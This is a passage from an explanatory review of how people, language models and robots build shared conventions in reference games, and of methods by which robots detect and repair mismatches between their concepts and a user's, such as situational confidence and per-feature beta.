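| Reasoning | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none |
| First-round accuracy of AI pairs | 56% | 92% |

Ordering errors explain part of the decline. If the director describes the seventh basket when it should describe the third, a matcher that understands the description will still put the wrong basket in third place. These errors could not happen in the tangram game, where the software marked the target. Zeng and colleagues don't report how much of the decline came from ordering errors, so readers can't use the 77% to judge how well the two copies understood each other's descriptions.

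Switching off reasoning probably made such slips more likely. Zeng and colleagues ran a few more games between copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. In the last round, these pairs scored 92% with low and medium effort and 100% with high. They conclude that reasoning did not lead to common ground, since accuracy fluctuated instead of rising steadily. But they ran each setting only once or twice, and one basket is worth eight points. Pairs that start with 11 or 12 baskets right also have almost no room to improve. The extra games show neither the decline of the main experiment nor the learning that Jones and colleagues found.

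Feedback probably explains much of the rise from 56% to 99%. After every turn, both copies of GPT-5 learned which figure the description belonged to. The descriptions stayed long and changed little, so a matcher could later find the earlier description with nearly the same words and choose the figure that went with it. Swapping roles helped too, because each copy could reuse its partner's successful wording. Matching this way takes a good memory for text and may hardly require seeing the figure as a dancer or as anything else. Researchers who train models for these games shuffle the pictures to block a similar shortcut.

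Some models do poorly even with accuracy reports and a full record of the conversation. Zhao and Conwell (2025, *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*) gave pairs of models both. The pairs' accuracy stayed between 10% and 30% over six rounds, while human pairs had gone from 78% to 96% with the same figures. The directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate, which suggests that the problem lay with the matchers. *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026) lists the five models as GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older or smaller than the models in the two larger studies.

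### Partners who never met

Two copies of one model may use the same words because they settled on them together, or because each would have used those words with anyone. Matching words therefore don't show that the models settled on a shared description, and neither do high scores. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models chatted to find out which of their photographs they had in common. Pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, not far below the human average of 16.6, but they used 800 words in 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns. Some of GPT-4.1's points also came from copying the partner's answers, which works when both players have the same correct answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini scored lower.

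Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, therefore compared real partners with matched strangers. They selected moments from two different pairs' games when both pairs were discussing the same tangram. The moments came at a similar stage and, where possible, matched in the number of turns and in whether the matcher chose correctly. The researchers then paired one speaker from each game as if the two had been partners. Both speakers had experience with the figure, but not with each other. If overlap in wording comes from partners' shared history, it should shrink in these artificial pairs.

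They applied this to 42 human pairs from an existing set of recordings and to 45 pairs of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. They checked whether each turn contained an expression that both speakers used, counting close variants such as "the angular piece" and "angled form" as the same.

In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained an expression the partners shared. This was rare in artificial pairs of people who had not played together, and 13 of those 21 pairs had no expression in common. For GPT-5, the average share of turns was 98% for both real partners and strangers, so its two copies would have spoken alike even if they had never played together.

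The result for GPT-5 is less conclusive than it looks. Its turns averaged almost 60 words, compared with about 7 for people, so nearly every turn was bound to contain something the other copy had also written. Strangers already scored 98% on this measure, which left almost no room for shared history to raise the score. When Wang and colleagues counted how often shared expressions occurred, real GPT-5 pairs scored modestly higher than strangers in the middle of the game. The copies also had few chances to build on earlier descriptions, because they discussed each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. The control shows that overlap between copies of a model is not evidence that they formed an agreement, but it doesn't rule one out.

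GPT-5 gained little from experience in this game. Human pairs needed an average of 3.9 turns per figure in their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session, and towards the end they used about 30% of the content words they had started with. GPT-5 needed about two turns throughout and kept around 90% of its words. It found the right figure in 95% of rounds, but it failed more often later on, when it had the most shared history to draw on. The partners swapped roles and learned whether each guess was right, as in the study by Jones and colleagues, so those two conditions do not guarantee improvement.

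A matched-strangers test would reveal more in the games Jones and colleagues ran, because their copies of GPT-5 started at 56% and must have learned something. Researchers could also change partners halfway, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people. If a copy of GPT-5 with experience from another game did as well as the original partner, the original pair would not have learned anything specific to each other.

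People adapt their wording to AI systems. *A model of rational interlocutors*, a 2026 paper on how speakers and listeners choose and interpret words, cites a study by Blevins of typed conversations with one company's language models. The paper reports that users moved towards the models' vocabulary and style about as much as people move towards each other's in writing. Growing agreement in wording does not by itself show better understanding. The director who adopted "feet" for the rabbit basket also came to share her partner's wording, but her partner understood her no better for it.

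### Training a model to form conventions

Language models have no built-in incentive to use fewer words, but developers can add one through training. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 as a speaker that described pictures to a listener model. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and the listener guessed the picture from each one. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that was longer or had led to a wrong guess.

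The trained model then played with new people, describing one of four pictures at a time. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the game, while its listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. In one game, two of the photographs showed kites, and the model stopped mentioning kites because doing so did not help to tell the pictures apart. Hawkins and colleagues had found that people also keep the words that pick out one figure.

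The new names also saved the listeners time. By the fourth time a photograph came up, they responded 52% faster to the trained model than to one that did not adapt, and 35% faster for tangrams.

The reward had to include both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. A speaker trained only for brevity produced messages so cryptic that a listener model did little better than chance.

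Training on examples of human conversation has also helped, though less. For *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something in full and later refers to it more briefly. They trained two small open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief version for the later one. Using the full version first matters because a listener who hasn't heard it may not understand the brief one.

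The models played a game without pictures in which the speaker had to describe an everyday object without using its name. Over six rounds, Gemma shortened its messages by 26% and Llama by 14%. For example, the description of a waterbed might change from "the mattress that is filled with liquid" to "the liquid-filled mattress". The original versions of both models did not become more efficient, and neither did GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions and examples in the prompt did not work well.

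People still ended up with much shorter messages, at 17 characters compared with Gemma's 31. The human figure excludes about a third of the participants, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because some thought the rules required it. The listener was always another model, so this game, unlike the picture games, doesn't show that people would have understood the trained speakers.

In both studies, the trained model only spoke, and its listener could not ask questions or propose a better name. The model learned to build conventions from its own descriptions, which is different from adopting a user's.

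### Newer models as matchers

Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as matchers. The models received descriptions of dogs, baskets and tangrams taken from successful human pairs. In some conditions they could ask questions, which GPT-5.4 answered as the director.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 88% of the time from a description alone and 90% when it could ask questions. GPT-5.5 scored 66% and 70%. With only the description of a tangram, Gemini scored within 6 points of the human matchers, while GPT-5.5 scored 58 points below them. The other models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL (in two sizes), and all of these scored far below people overall.

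Asking questions helped when the models already had a good description to refine. When they got no description and had to find the item by asking yes-or-no questions, they all did worse, and the best, GPT-5.5, was right 60% of the time. More reasoning made the questions more useful. Medium effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on tangrams from 52% to 61% when it could ask questions, but hardly changed it when it could not. High effort added almost nothing more. Most models were also overconfident in their choices.

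The models generally understood descriptions written by GPT-5.4 better than those written by people. So a developer who tests an agent with a simulated user may overestimate how well the agent will understand real people.

Wang and Rambow also gave three models four rounds of descriptions from the same human pairs. The models improved on some sets of pictures but not others. Like Schober and Clark's overhearers, they received descriptions that the speakers had shortened for somebody else. Earlier exchanges do help models in this position. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues found in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* that when models lacked the relevant earlier descriptions, they were much worse than people at interpreting descriptions from repeated games, but they improved dramatically over the game when given those earlier descriptions.

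No person took part live in these tests, so they show how well a model follows human descriptions, but not whether a model and a person can agree on new ones. Developers have since released stronger models, and the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 shows how much the result can depend on the model tested.

### Cost, partner or perception

Researchers have offered three explanations for the trouble in mixed pairs. The simplest is that people shorten their descriptions to save effort, while a model can write 58 words as easily as six. The training results support this as an explanation of length, because Gemma began to shorten its messages when brevity became part of the reward. But it doesn't explain why partners misunderstand each other, since GPT-5 with the "leaping dancer" prompt was as brief as a person and still did badly with people. Nor does it explain why a model fails as a matcher,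 when its partner does the writing. In the basket game, the mixed pairs with a person as director had the lowest accuracy in the first round.

This argument has a gap, because the prompt gave GPT-5 no reason to weigh brevity against success. It told GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions as the game went on, whether or not its partner understood them. A person who wants to save effort also has to avoid the extra work that a misunderstanding causes, so she shortens a description when she has reason to think it will still be understood. Gemma's reward similarly combined brevity with success. The prompt experiment shows only that brevity alone is not enough.

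The second explanation is that models do not keep track of what a particular partner has understood. GPT-5.2 gave its human matchers new details for baskets they had already found, and answered a complaint about a repeated basket as if nothing were wrong. GPT-5 with its original prompt was no more likely to keep a description that had worked for a human partner than one that had failed. Wang and colleagues' control also supports this explanation, but its measure was near its ceiling, which limits what the result can show.

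Poor tracking cannot explain why mixed pairs started the tangram game at 54% and human pairs at 81%, because the first round has no history to track. It also does not explain the second experiment very well, because GPT-5 kept more of its wording after a success with a person and the pairs still fell short. Tan and colleagues' findings suggest that models can use a partner's earlier descriptions to interpret a new one. Tracking seems to be a weakness mainly when the model directs.

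Jones and colleagues favour the third explanation, that people and models have different biases in how they see and group the figures. Shared biases let a learner infer the concept somebody has in mind from a few examples. If GPT-5 sees a figure as two triangles above a square and its partner sees a skater, each can repeat the other's words without knowing which other figures those words fit. This explanation accounts for the main pattern in the tangram game, where two people or two copies of GPT-5 did well together but a person paired with GPT-5 did not. It also fits the finding that models understand descriptions by GPT-5.4 better than descriptions by people.

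Pairs of different models should also have trouble, so they provide a further test. Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5. Scores for pairs with Gemini fell to 50% by the fourth round, and pairs with Claude started at 25% or 33%, while pairs of GPT-5.2 copies had started above 90%. But there were only one or two games of each kind, the models used little or no reasoning, and a first-round score of 25% may mean that they had trouble with the task itself.

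One result from the tangram game fits the third explanation poorly. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same biases, yet in the first block they understood each other only 56% of the time, hardly more often than a person and GPT-5 did. If they saw the figures the same way, they should have had an advantage from the start. They gained one only after feedback had linked each description to a figure, and they could have used that feedback by remembering the wording.

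Poor visual perception would explain that low start better than different biases would. Bingham tested six simpler models, which match text to pictures, on first descriptions of 12 tangrams. They were right between 15% and 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people. In a larger collection of more than a thousand tangrams, one of these models did slightly worse on the shapes that people also find hard to name. The correlation was weak, but it is some evidence against the idea that such models see the figures entirely differently from people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on human descriptions suggest that some of the difficulty disappears as models' vision improves.

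The successful tangram training doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. Before Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded their model for brevity, they had to train its vision on people's descriptions of tangrams, because otherwise it couldn't describe different figures distinctly. The model that developed names people could use had therefore been taught how people see the shapes as well as rewarded for brevity. With photographs, which models can already describe, the reward was enough without this extra training.

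None of these experiments measured how a model groups the figures independently of the words it uses. Researchers could compare a person's and a model's similarity ratings before and after a game, as Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues did with human pairs. If the ratings already agree and the pair still fails, the problem is how the model uses the conversation. If the ratings differ, a robot may fetch a user's gravy boat every time she asks for "the swan" but still be unable to tell which of her other dishes look like birds.

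## How an agent can detect that its concepts do not fit

The kitchen robot's user does not know that it sorts objects into glass and not glass, so she cannot tell it that this is the wrong division. The robot has to detect the mismatch from her feedback. Ordinary reward inference is little help, because it only compares the goals in the robot's hypothesis space with each other. If all of them explain a correction badly, the robot still shifts its belief towards the one that explains it best.

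*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) argued that a robot should also consider whether any of its goals is right. It proposed that the robot estimate its situational confidence, meaning how well any of its hypotheses explains the feedback it gets. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from corrections to demonstrations.

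### Inferring beta along with the goal

Most methods fix beta, the user's reliability in the noisy-choice model, in advance. Here the robot infers it together with the goal:

P(goal, β | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | goal, β) × P(goal, β)

The robot keeps a probability for every pair of a goal and a beta, and updates them all after each piece of feedback, as the observer in the bakery example did for preferences and construals. If a pair's beta is high, she should nearly always choose what is best by that goal, so the pair loses most of its probability when she chooses something else. If the beta is 0, every choice is equally likely, so no choice is strong evidence against the pair. Feedback that fits none of the goals therefore moves probability towards the low betas. If the most probable beta falls below a set threshold under every goal, the robot flags that its concepts may not fit.

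Suppose the robot is carrying a cup along the counter, with the sink on its left and the stove on its right. The user can push its arm left, lift it or push it right. The robot considers only two goals, avoiding the stove and avoiding the sink. In that order, the three corrections have costs of 0, 1 and 2 under the first goal and 2, 1 and 0 under the second. The probability of a correction is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β is either 0 or 5. The four combinations of goal and β are equally likely at first.

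| Goal and beta | She pushes left | She lifts | She pushes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the stove, β = 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Avoid the sink, β = 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Avoid the stove, β = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Avoid the sink, β = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

A cat is asleep on the counter, and the user lifts the robot's arm over it. A reliable user would hardly ever do this under either goal, so the probability that beta is 0 rises from 50% to 98%, while the probability of each goal stays at 50%. The robot has learned nothing false about the stove or the sink, and it has strong evidence that the user cares about something else.

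Now suppose the cat is lying to the right and she pushes the arm left to avoid it. The robot gives "avoid the stove" a probability of about 80%, although she wasn't avoiding the stove. The probability that beta is 5 rises from 50% to 60%, so the robot also becomes more confident that it understands her. It doesn't flag a problem, because the high beta is now more probable under "avoid the stove".

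Comparing betas across goals makes sense only if the goals use the same scale. Doubling a goal's weights and halving its beta would leave the predictions unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore scale every goal's weight vector to the same length.

They suggest several uses for the estimate. A robot working with a person could stop and ask what she means. A robot working alone could ignore corrections it cannot explain. It largely does this automatically when beta is near 0, because all the goals then predict the same thing. Ignoring her corrections keeps the robot from learning something false, but it is a poor response if she was trying to save a porcelain cup.

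### Wasted effort as a warning

A person pushing a robot arm expects it to respond at once, and there is no time to update thousands of pairs during a push. For corrections, the 2018 and 2020 papers therefore estimate beta from how much effort the person wastes. Suppose she pushes the arm away from her body, and the push also brings the cup a little closer to the table. If the robot knows about distance to the table but not about distance to people, it may conclude that she wants the cup lower. But someone who wanted that could have pushed straight down with much less force. The estimate is

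β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the push she gave, and u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount. The number of joints is k, which was seven for their arm, and λ is how much people mind the effort. With λ at 1, a push of strength 5 gives a beta of about 3.5 if a strength of 4.9 would have been enough, but only 0.15 if a strength of 1 would have been enough.

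To find out what counts as low, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each correct the arm as it carried a cup. They then recalculated beta as if the robot had known different features. Beta was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it. The robot could use these data to convert a beta into a probability that it had understood the push, and scale its learning accordingly.

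In the main study, 12 people who had never used the robot arm corrected it in four tasks. The arm carried the cup too high above the table in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In each pair, the robot's model included the relevant feature for one task but not the other. Each person saw the path they were supposed to teach and tried both a robot with a fixed beta and one that estimated beta.

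When the robot lacked the feature, estimating beta brought its path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections. The papers give p = 0.0046 for this, although the test statistic and degrees of freedom printed beside it imply about 0.02. Participants did not feel that the cautious robot understood them better or completed the task better. This is reasonable, because estimating beta reduced unintended learning but did not give the robot the missing feature, the angle of the cup.

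A robot can also step back when its confidence is low. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) studied robots that guess what a person is trying to do while she steers and help her do it. When none of the intentions the robot knows explains her steering, it hands back full control and watches, so that unwanted help does not distort what she does. In a user study, this worked better than earlier methods when the intention was unfamiliar to the robot, and equally well when it was familiar.

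### People who avoided themselves and taught a robot to avoid a laptop

Bobu and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the example of the cat on the right of the counter. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf, across a laptop, to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. It allowed 19 ways of weighting them and nine values of beta, from 0.01 to 100.

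When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the right goal with high confidence. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every goal and fell further when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

The researchers then changed where the person started. From the new position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot inferred from these paths, with high confidence, that it should avoid the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that kept clear of their bodies, and those demonstrations correctly left the robot with low confidence. Combining all the demonstrations kept its confidence low, although avoiding the laptop still seemed slightly more plausible than the other goals.

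Situational confidence therefore detects a missing feature only if none of the robot's existing features explains the person's behaviour well. If one of them varies along with the missing feature, the robot attributes the behaviour to it and does not detect that anything is missing. Feedback from a different situation can separate the two features. In the example of the counter, if the cat moves and the user's next correction is to lift the arm, with the same costs as before, the probability that beta is 0 rises to 97% and the probability of "avoid the stove" falls back to 51%.

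The robot can also doubt that its concepts fit even when it has the feature the person has in mind. It measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path, so the best possible path dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed there. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, which seemed natural to them but fell short of the best path by the robot's measure. A single demonstration left the robot unsure of the goal, although all 12 together were enough.

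A low beta can have several causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a robot that lacks the right goal from one that has the wrong model of how people choose. The user who takes the long way round because she thinks the serving hatch is stuck would also appear unreliable, even to a robot that knows exactly what she wants, and so would a careless user.

### Why a richer hypothesis space hides the problem

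Giving the robot in the laptop case more goals to consider makes it more likely that the right goal is among them, but it also makes it easier for a wrong goal to fit.

Suppose the robot at the counter also considers a third goal, keeping the cup high, which gives the three corrections penalties of 1, 0 and 1. All six pairs of goal and beta start out equally likely. When the user lifts the arm over the cat, the probability that beta is 0 stays at 50%, instead of rising to 98% as it did with two goals. The robot now gives "keep the cup high" a probability of 66%. It may lift cups over empty counters from then on, with no sign that the user lifted the arm because of the cat.

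A robot with a very large hypothesis space could find a goal that explains almost any single correction. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, and the only remedy they see is more varied feedback. As varied corrections accumulate, eventually no single goal explains them all. Designers may make an agent more flexible in the hope that it can learn the user's concept, but the agent then needs more feedback before it can detect that it has failed.

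### Missing features and features that stay behind

When no goal fits the feedback, the robot might lack the right feature, or it might have the feature but fail to recognise it in a new setting. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) argues that treating every failure as a missing feature would be a mistake. The robot would learn a new feature whenever a change such as moved furniture kept it from recognising one it already had, and these near-duplicates would give it more ways to explain feedback by coincidence.

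Their simulated robot arm trained at a table with a laptop and a vase. It learned one feature for staying away from each object, but both features depended on the whole scene, so the robot could not match each feature to its object. After the laptop was moved, the person pushed the arm away as it passed the laptop's new position. Both features were 0 there with or without the push, so neither could explain the push.

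The robot's diagnosis takes three steps:

1. It measures how far the laptop has moved.
2. It shifts both its planned path and the corrected path by that distance, back to where the laptop stood during training.
3. It checks whether the push would have made sense there.

At the old position, the laptop feature had a value of 20.13 for the planned path and 18.6 for the corrected one. The push would have lowered this value, as a person avoiding a laptop would want. The vase feature was 0 for both paths. The robot concluded that the first feature belonged to the laptop and should move with it. If neither feature had explained the push at the old position, the robot would have concluded that a feature was missing and asked the person to teach it one.

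The kitchen robot that learned to be careful around the top shelf could use the same check when someone rearranges the cupboard. It would find that the user's corrections make sense if it should be careful around the cups, wherever they are.

The evidence for this method is thin, since it comes from simulation with two objects and two features. The method also assumes that each correction concerns one feature, and that the robot knows which objects have moved or can try the possibilities in turn. Lourenço and colleagues leave to later work the case where the robot learned a feature wrongly because it saw too few examples. Shifting the path would not expose that error, because the feature was wrong everywhere from the start.

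### Features that vary from one demonstration to the next

The methods described so far look for feedback that the robot cannot explain. Two papers from 2026 look instead for features about which the user's demonstrations give little information. A user showing the robot how to carry coffee across a table may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at 10 centimetres on one run and 50 on the next. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

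*Robots That Know What to Ask* expresses this by giving every feature its own beta:

P(path) ∝ exp(sum of β × weight × value, over all features)

If beta is 0 for distance to the laptop, that feature's weight has no effect on the probability of any path, so the agent cannot tell from the demonstrations how much the person cares about the laptop.

The robot finds such features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. The threshold for high variation depends on the feature, so the robot compares its measurement with the variation in simulated demonstrations, where some demonstrators attend to the feature and others ignore it. It then says which feature it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the combined set, it gives that feature a low beta in the old demonstrations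 and a high one in the new.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five extra ones, this method recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features, no matter which of the four features the demonstrator had neglected. When the demonstrator had neglected two features, the method was still faster, but how much faster depended on which two.

The researchers then had 12 people teach a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, first showed its current behaviour, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers scored what the robot learned from 0 (the worst available path) to 1 (the best).

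| What the robot did before asking | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature helped, but the gain was small and came largely from the different betas. Without them, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name changed the score by −0.017, much like the other demonstrations. When the researchers used the different betas in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. Naming the feature still matters, because using those betas is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to. Naming it also changed what people did, since those who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it was getting wrong. But it did not make the work feel easier, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

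Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, argue that asking for more demonstrations returns the problem to a user who has already struggled with it. Their robot instead asks the user to compare two paths. It keeps what the demonstrations taught it about the features the user attended to, discards what they suggested about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the most informative comparison. Because the robot is uncertain mainly about the neglected features, the two paths tend to differ in those.

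In simulation, this improved the score by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. In a study with 12 people, the better starting beliefs improved the result, as did an explanation of what to look for. Using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

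Explanations may do harm later on. In simulations with one neglected feature, they helped at first, but the score then declined as the robot asked more questions. If the user attends only to the distance from the person, the robot cannot learn from her answers how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

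Neither study with people tested detection, because the researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected. Merker and colleagues note that a wrong diagnosis affects everything the robot does next. In their simulations, a robot that mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one discarded useful information and started out worse.

More importantly for a concept mismatch, both methods assume that the feature is already on the robot's list. The robot can calculate how much distance to the laptop varies because it already measures that distance, but it can't do the same for hairline cracks if it has no measure of them. In the simulations with irrelevant objects, a language model also shortened the list beforehand by judging what a typical person would consider necessary. That is sensible for ignoring a banana on the table, but it could also remove the feature that makes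 one user's concept unusual, such as whether enamel can chip.

### What each signal misses

An agent can look for a mismatch in four main ways: checking how badly its goals fit the feedback, searching the feedback for contradictions, testing itself on chosen cases, or asking the user what she expects it to do. All four can reveal a grouping that is too coarse or that cuts across the user's, provided the feedback or test includes objects from both sides of the line she draws. Each works less well on at least one of the other three kinds of mismatch.

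| Signal | What would alert the kitchen robot | Kind of mismatch it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | A push that none of its goals calls for | A grouping that is too fine, or a missing feature that varies along with a known one |
| Inconsistent feedback | Opposite answers about a porcelain cup and a steel pan | A grouping that is too fine |
| Disagreement on cases the robot chooses | She wants porcelain carried more slowly than it planned | A missing feature |
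| The person restates the rule | She says "breakable things" and it has learned "glass things" | The same word with a different boundary |
| The person predicts behaviour | She expects a slow movement and it has planned a fast one | A missing feature, if the test scenes leave it out |

A robot cannot detect that its grouping is too fine by looking for feedback that fits poorly. If it groups wine glasses separately from cups, the user's approval of how it carries the glasses fits perfectly, but the robot learns nothing from it about the cups. A single correction also seldom reveals that a grouping is too coarse. When the user first stops the robot from rushing a porcelain cup, the rule "carry everything slowly" fits the correction very well.

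Contradictions emerge when the user later complains that the robot was slow with a steel pan. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest measuring them with r², the share of the variation in people's evaluations that the observed features account for. The rest, 1 − r², is due to something the features leave out. In the kitchen with ten objects, half fragile and half sturdy, the user's evaluations have a variance of 1, and a robot with two groups can reduce its error to 0.64 at best. So r² is 0.36, and 64% of the variation comes from something the robot does not register. Repeating some questions would show how much of that is carelessness. This measure also does not reveal a grouping that is too fine, since the user's answers about glass and her answers about porcelain are each consistent. It can also fail to reveal a different boundary if the user only says "careful with the fragile things" and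 never mentions her enamel bowl.

A person can test an agent on chosen cases before it makes a mistake. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test, because a few well-chosen questions are used to check whether a robot will behave correctly by the person's standards. They prove that a short test can verify this exactly for a robot that always acts on its reward function, if the tester can ask about its rewards or which of two paths it prefers. Exact proof is impossible if the tester can only ask what action the robot would take. If the tester can build the test environments, two carefully designed ones can be enough to cover infinitely many others.

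The proofs assume that the user and the robot share features, so the user can work out from a few answers how the robot will behave everywhere else. Without shared features she can't, and someone has to choose test cases that reveal the difference. The robot can choose cases only by differences it registers, so it would never ask about the cracked mug as opposed to the sound one. The user would see the crack, but she has no way of knowing that the robot doesn't. Testing everyday objects picked at random avoids relying on either side's concepts, though it will often miss rare cases.

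A person's expectations can reveal differences that neither side thought to test. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle with coloured shapes. Some participants said what they meant to teach, a language model matched their words to a list of concepts, and the system compared these with what the robot had learned:

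mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts the person intended) / (all concepts the robot learned)

People who received feedback based on this score taught the robot better than those who were told only about its performance or told nothing. But the formula, as printed, doesn't count intended concepts that the robot failed to learn. In one of the paper's examples, a person means to teach "different shapes and colors" but shows only two different shapes, so the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives a mismatch of 0.5, but the formula gives 0 because the one concept the robot learned was one she intended. Dividing by the number of concepts she intended would give 0.5.

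The method also works only with concepts on a fixed list. If the user's concept is not on it, the language model may choose the nearest entry, which would hide the difference. When the user and the agent both describe the rule as "carry fragile things slowly", their descriptions match even if only one of them counts the enamel bowl as fragile.

Asking the user to predict what the robot will do in particular cases avoids this difficulty. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people watched a robot and then predicted what it would do in new environments. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) uses a person's wrong predictions to infer what she misunderstands about the robot's reward, then selects demonstrations to correct her. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) follows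 a similar cycle of demonstrations, tests and feedback. These projects aim to teach people how the robot behaves, but a designer can use the same tests to find faults in the robot's concepts. Suppose the user has watched the robot carry glass slowly and wrongly predicts that it will carry a porcelain cup slowly too. Her mistake shows, before the robot moves the cup, that it separates glass from porcelain when it should treat them alike.

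When the robot asks a user to predict its behavior, it also needs to ask whether she wants that behavior. A user who has seen the robot rush three cups will correctly predict that it will rush the fourth, even if she doesn't want it to. And if the robot builds the test scenes from its own description of the kitchen, a cracked mug will look like any other mug, so she will have no reason to expect special care.

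Questions can also show the user what the robot has understood. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) found that when questions were chosen only to inform the robot, people learned no more about its understanding than they did from random questions. When questions were chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, it learned no more about what people wanted than it did from random ones. A method that weighed both aims when choosing questions achieved both. For example, when a robot asks whether to carry the chopping board slowly "like the wine glass", it gets the user's answer, and the user can see that it has grouped the two objects together.

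### How often agents ask

Agents built on language models can represent a very wide range of goals, so they can find a plausible reading of almost any instruction. Poor fit is therefore a weak signal that their concepts differ from the user's, and they depend more on asking the user. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information-finding tasks, which had most of the unstated requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

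The models also often failed to ask about what the user had left out. Of the 609 questions they asked, 24% concerned something she had left out, 53% concerned something she had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that received incomplete or conflicting instructions and could ask about them. Some agents chose the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

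Asking does not always help, either. When *PersonaCUABench* compared runs of the same task in which the agent did and did not ask the user a question, the runs with a question did better for four models and worse for five. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent succeeded when it carried out the original request without asking.

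## How a mismatch can be repaired

When the kitchen robot carries a porcelain cup too fast, its user can stop it and save the cup, but the robot may carry the next one just as fast. She has corrected an output, which is one thing the agent did or produced. A repair changes the agent's task concept, so that it groups situations differently and behaves differently even in cases nobody has mentioned. A new case can show whether the concept has changed. If the robot now carries this cup slowly but still rushes with a porcelain vase, the user has corrected its behavior without repairing its concept.

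### Why "less childish" may not help

Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate the difference with their poster for a five-year-old. The designer, who could be a person or an AI system, has added bright colours and cartoons, but the client wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the client asks for something "less childish", the designer may remove the cartoons and tone down the colours but leave just as much text. The request may even make the poster worse, because the designer could take it to mean that the reader is older and can cope with more text.

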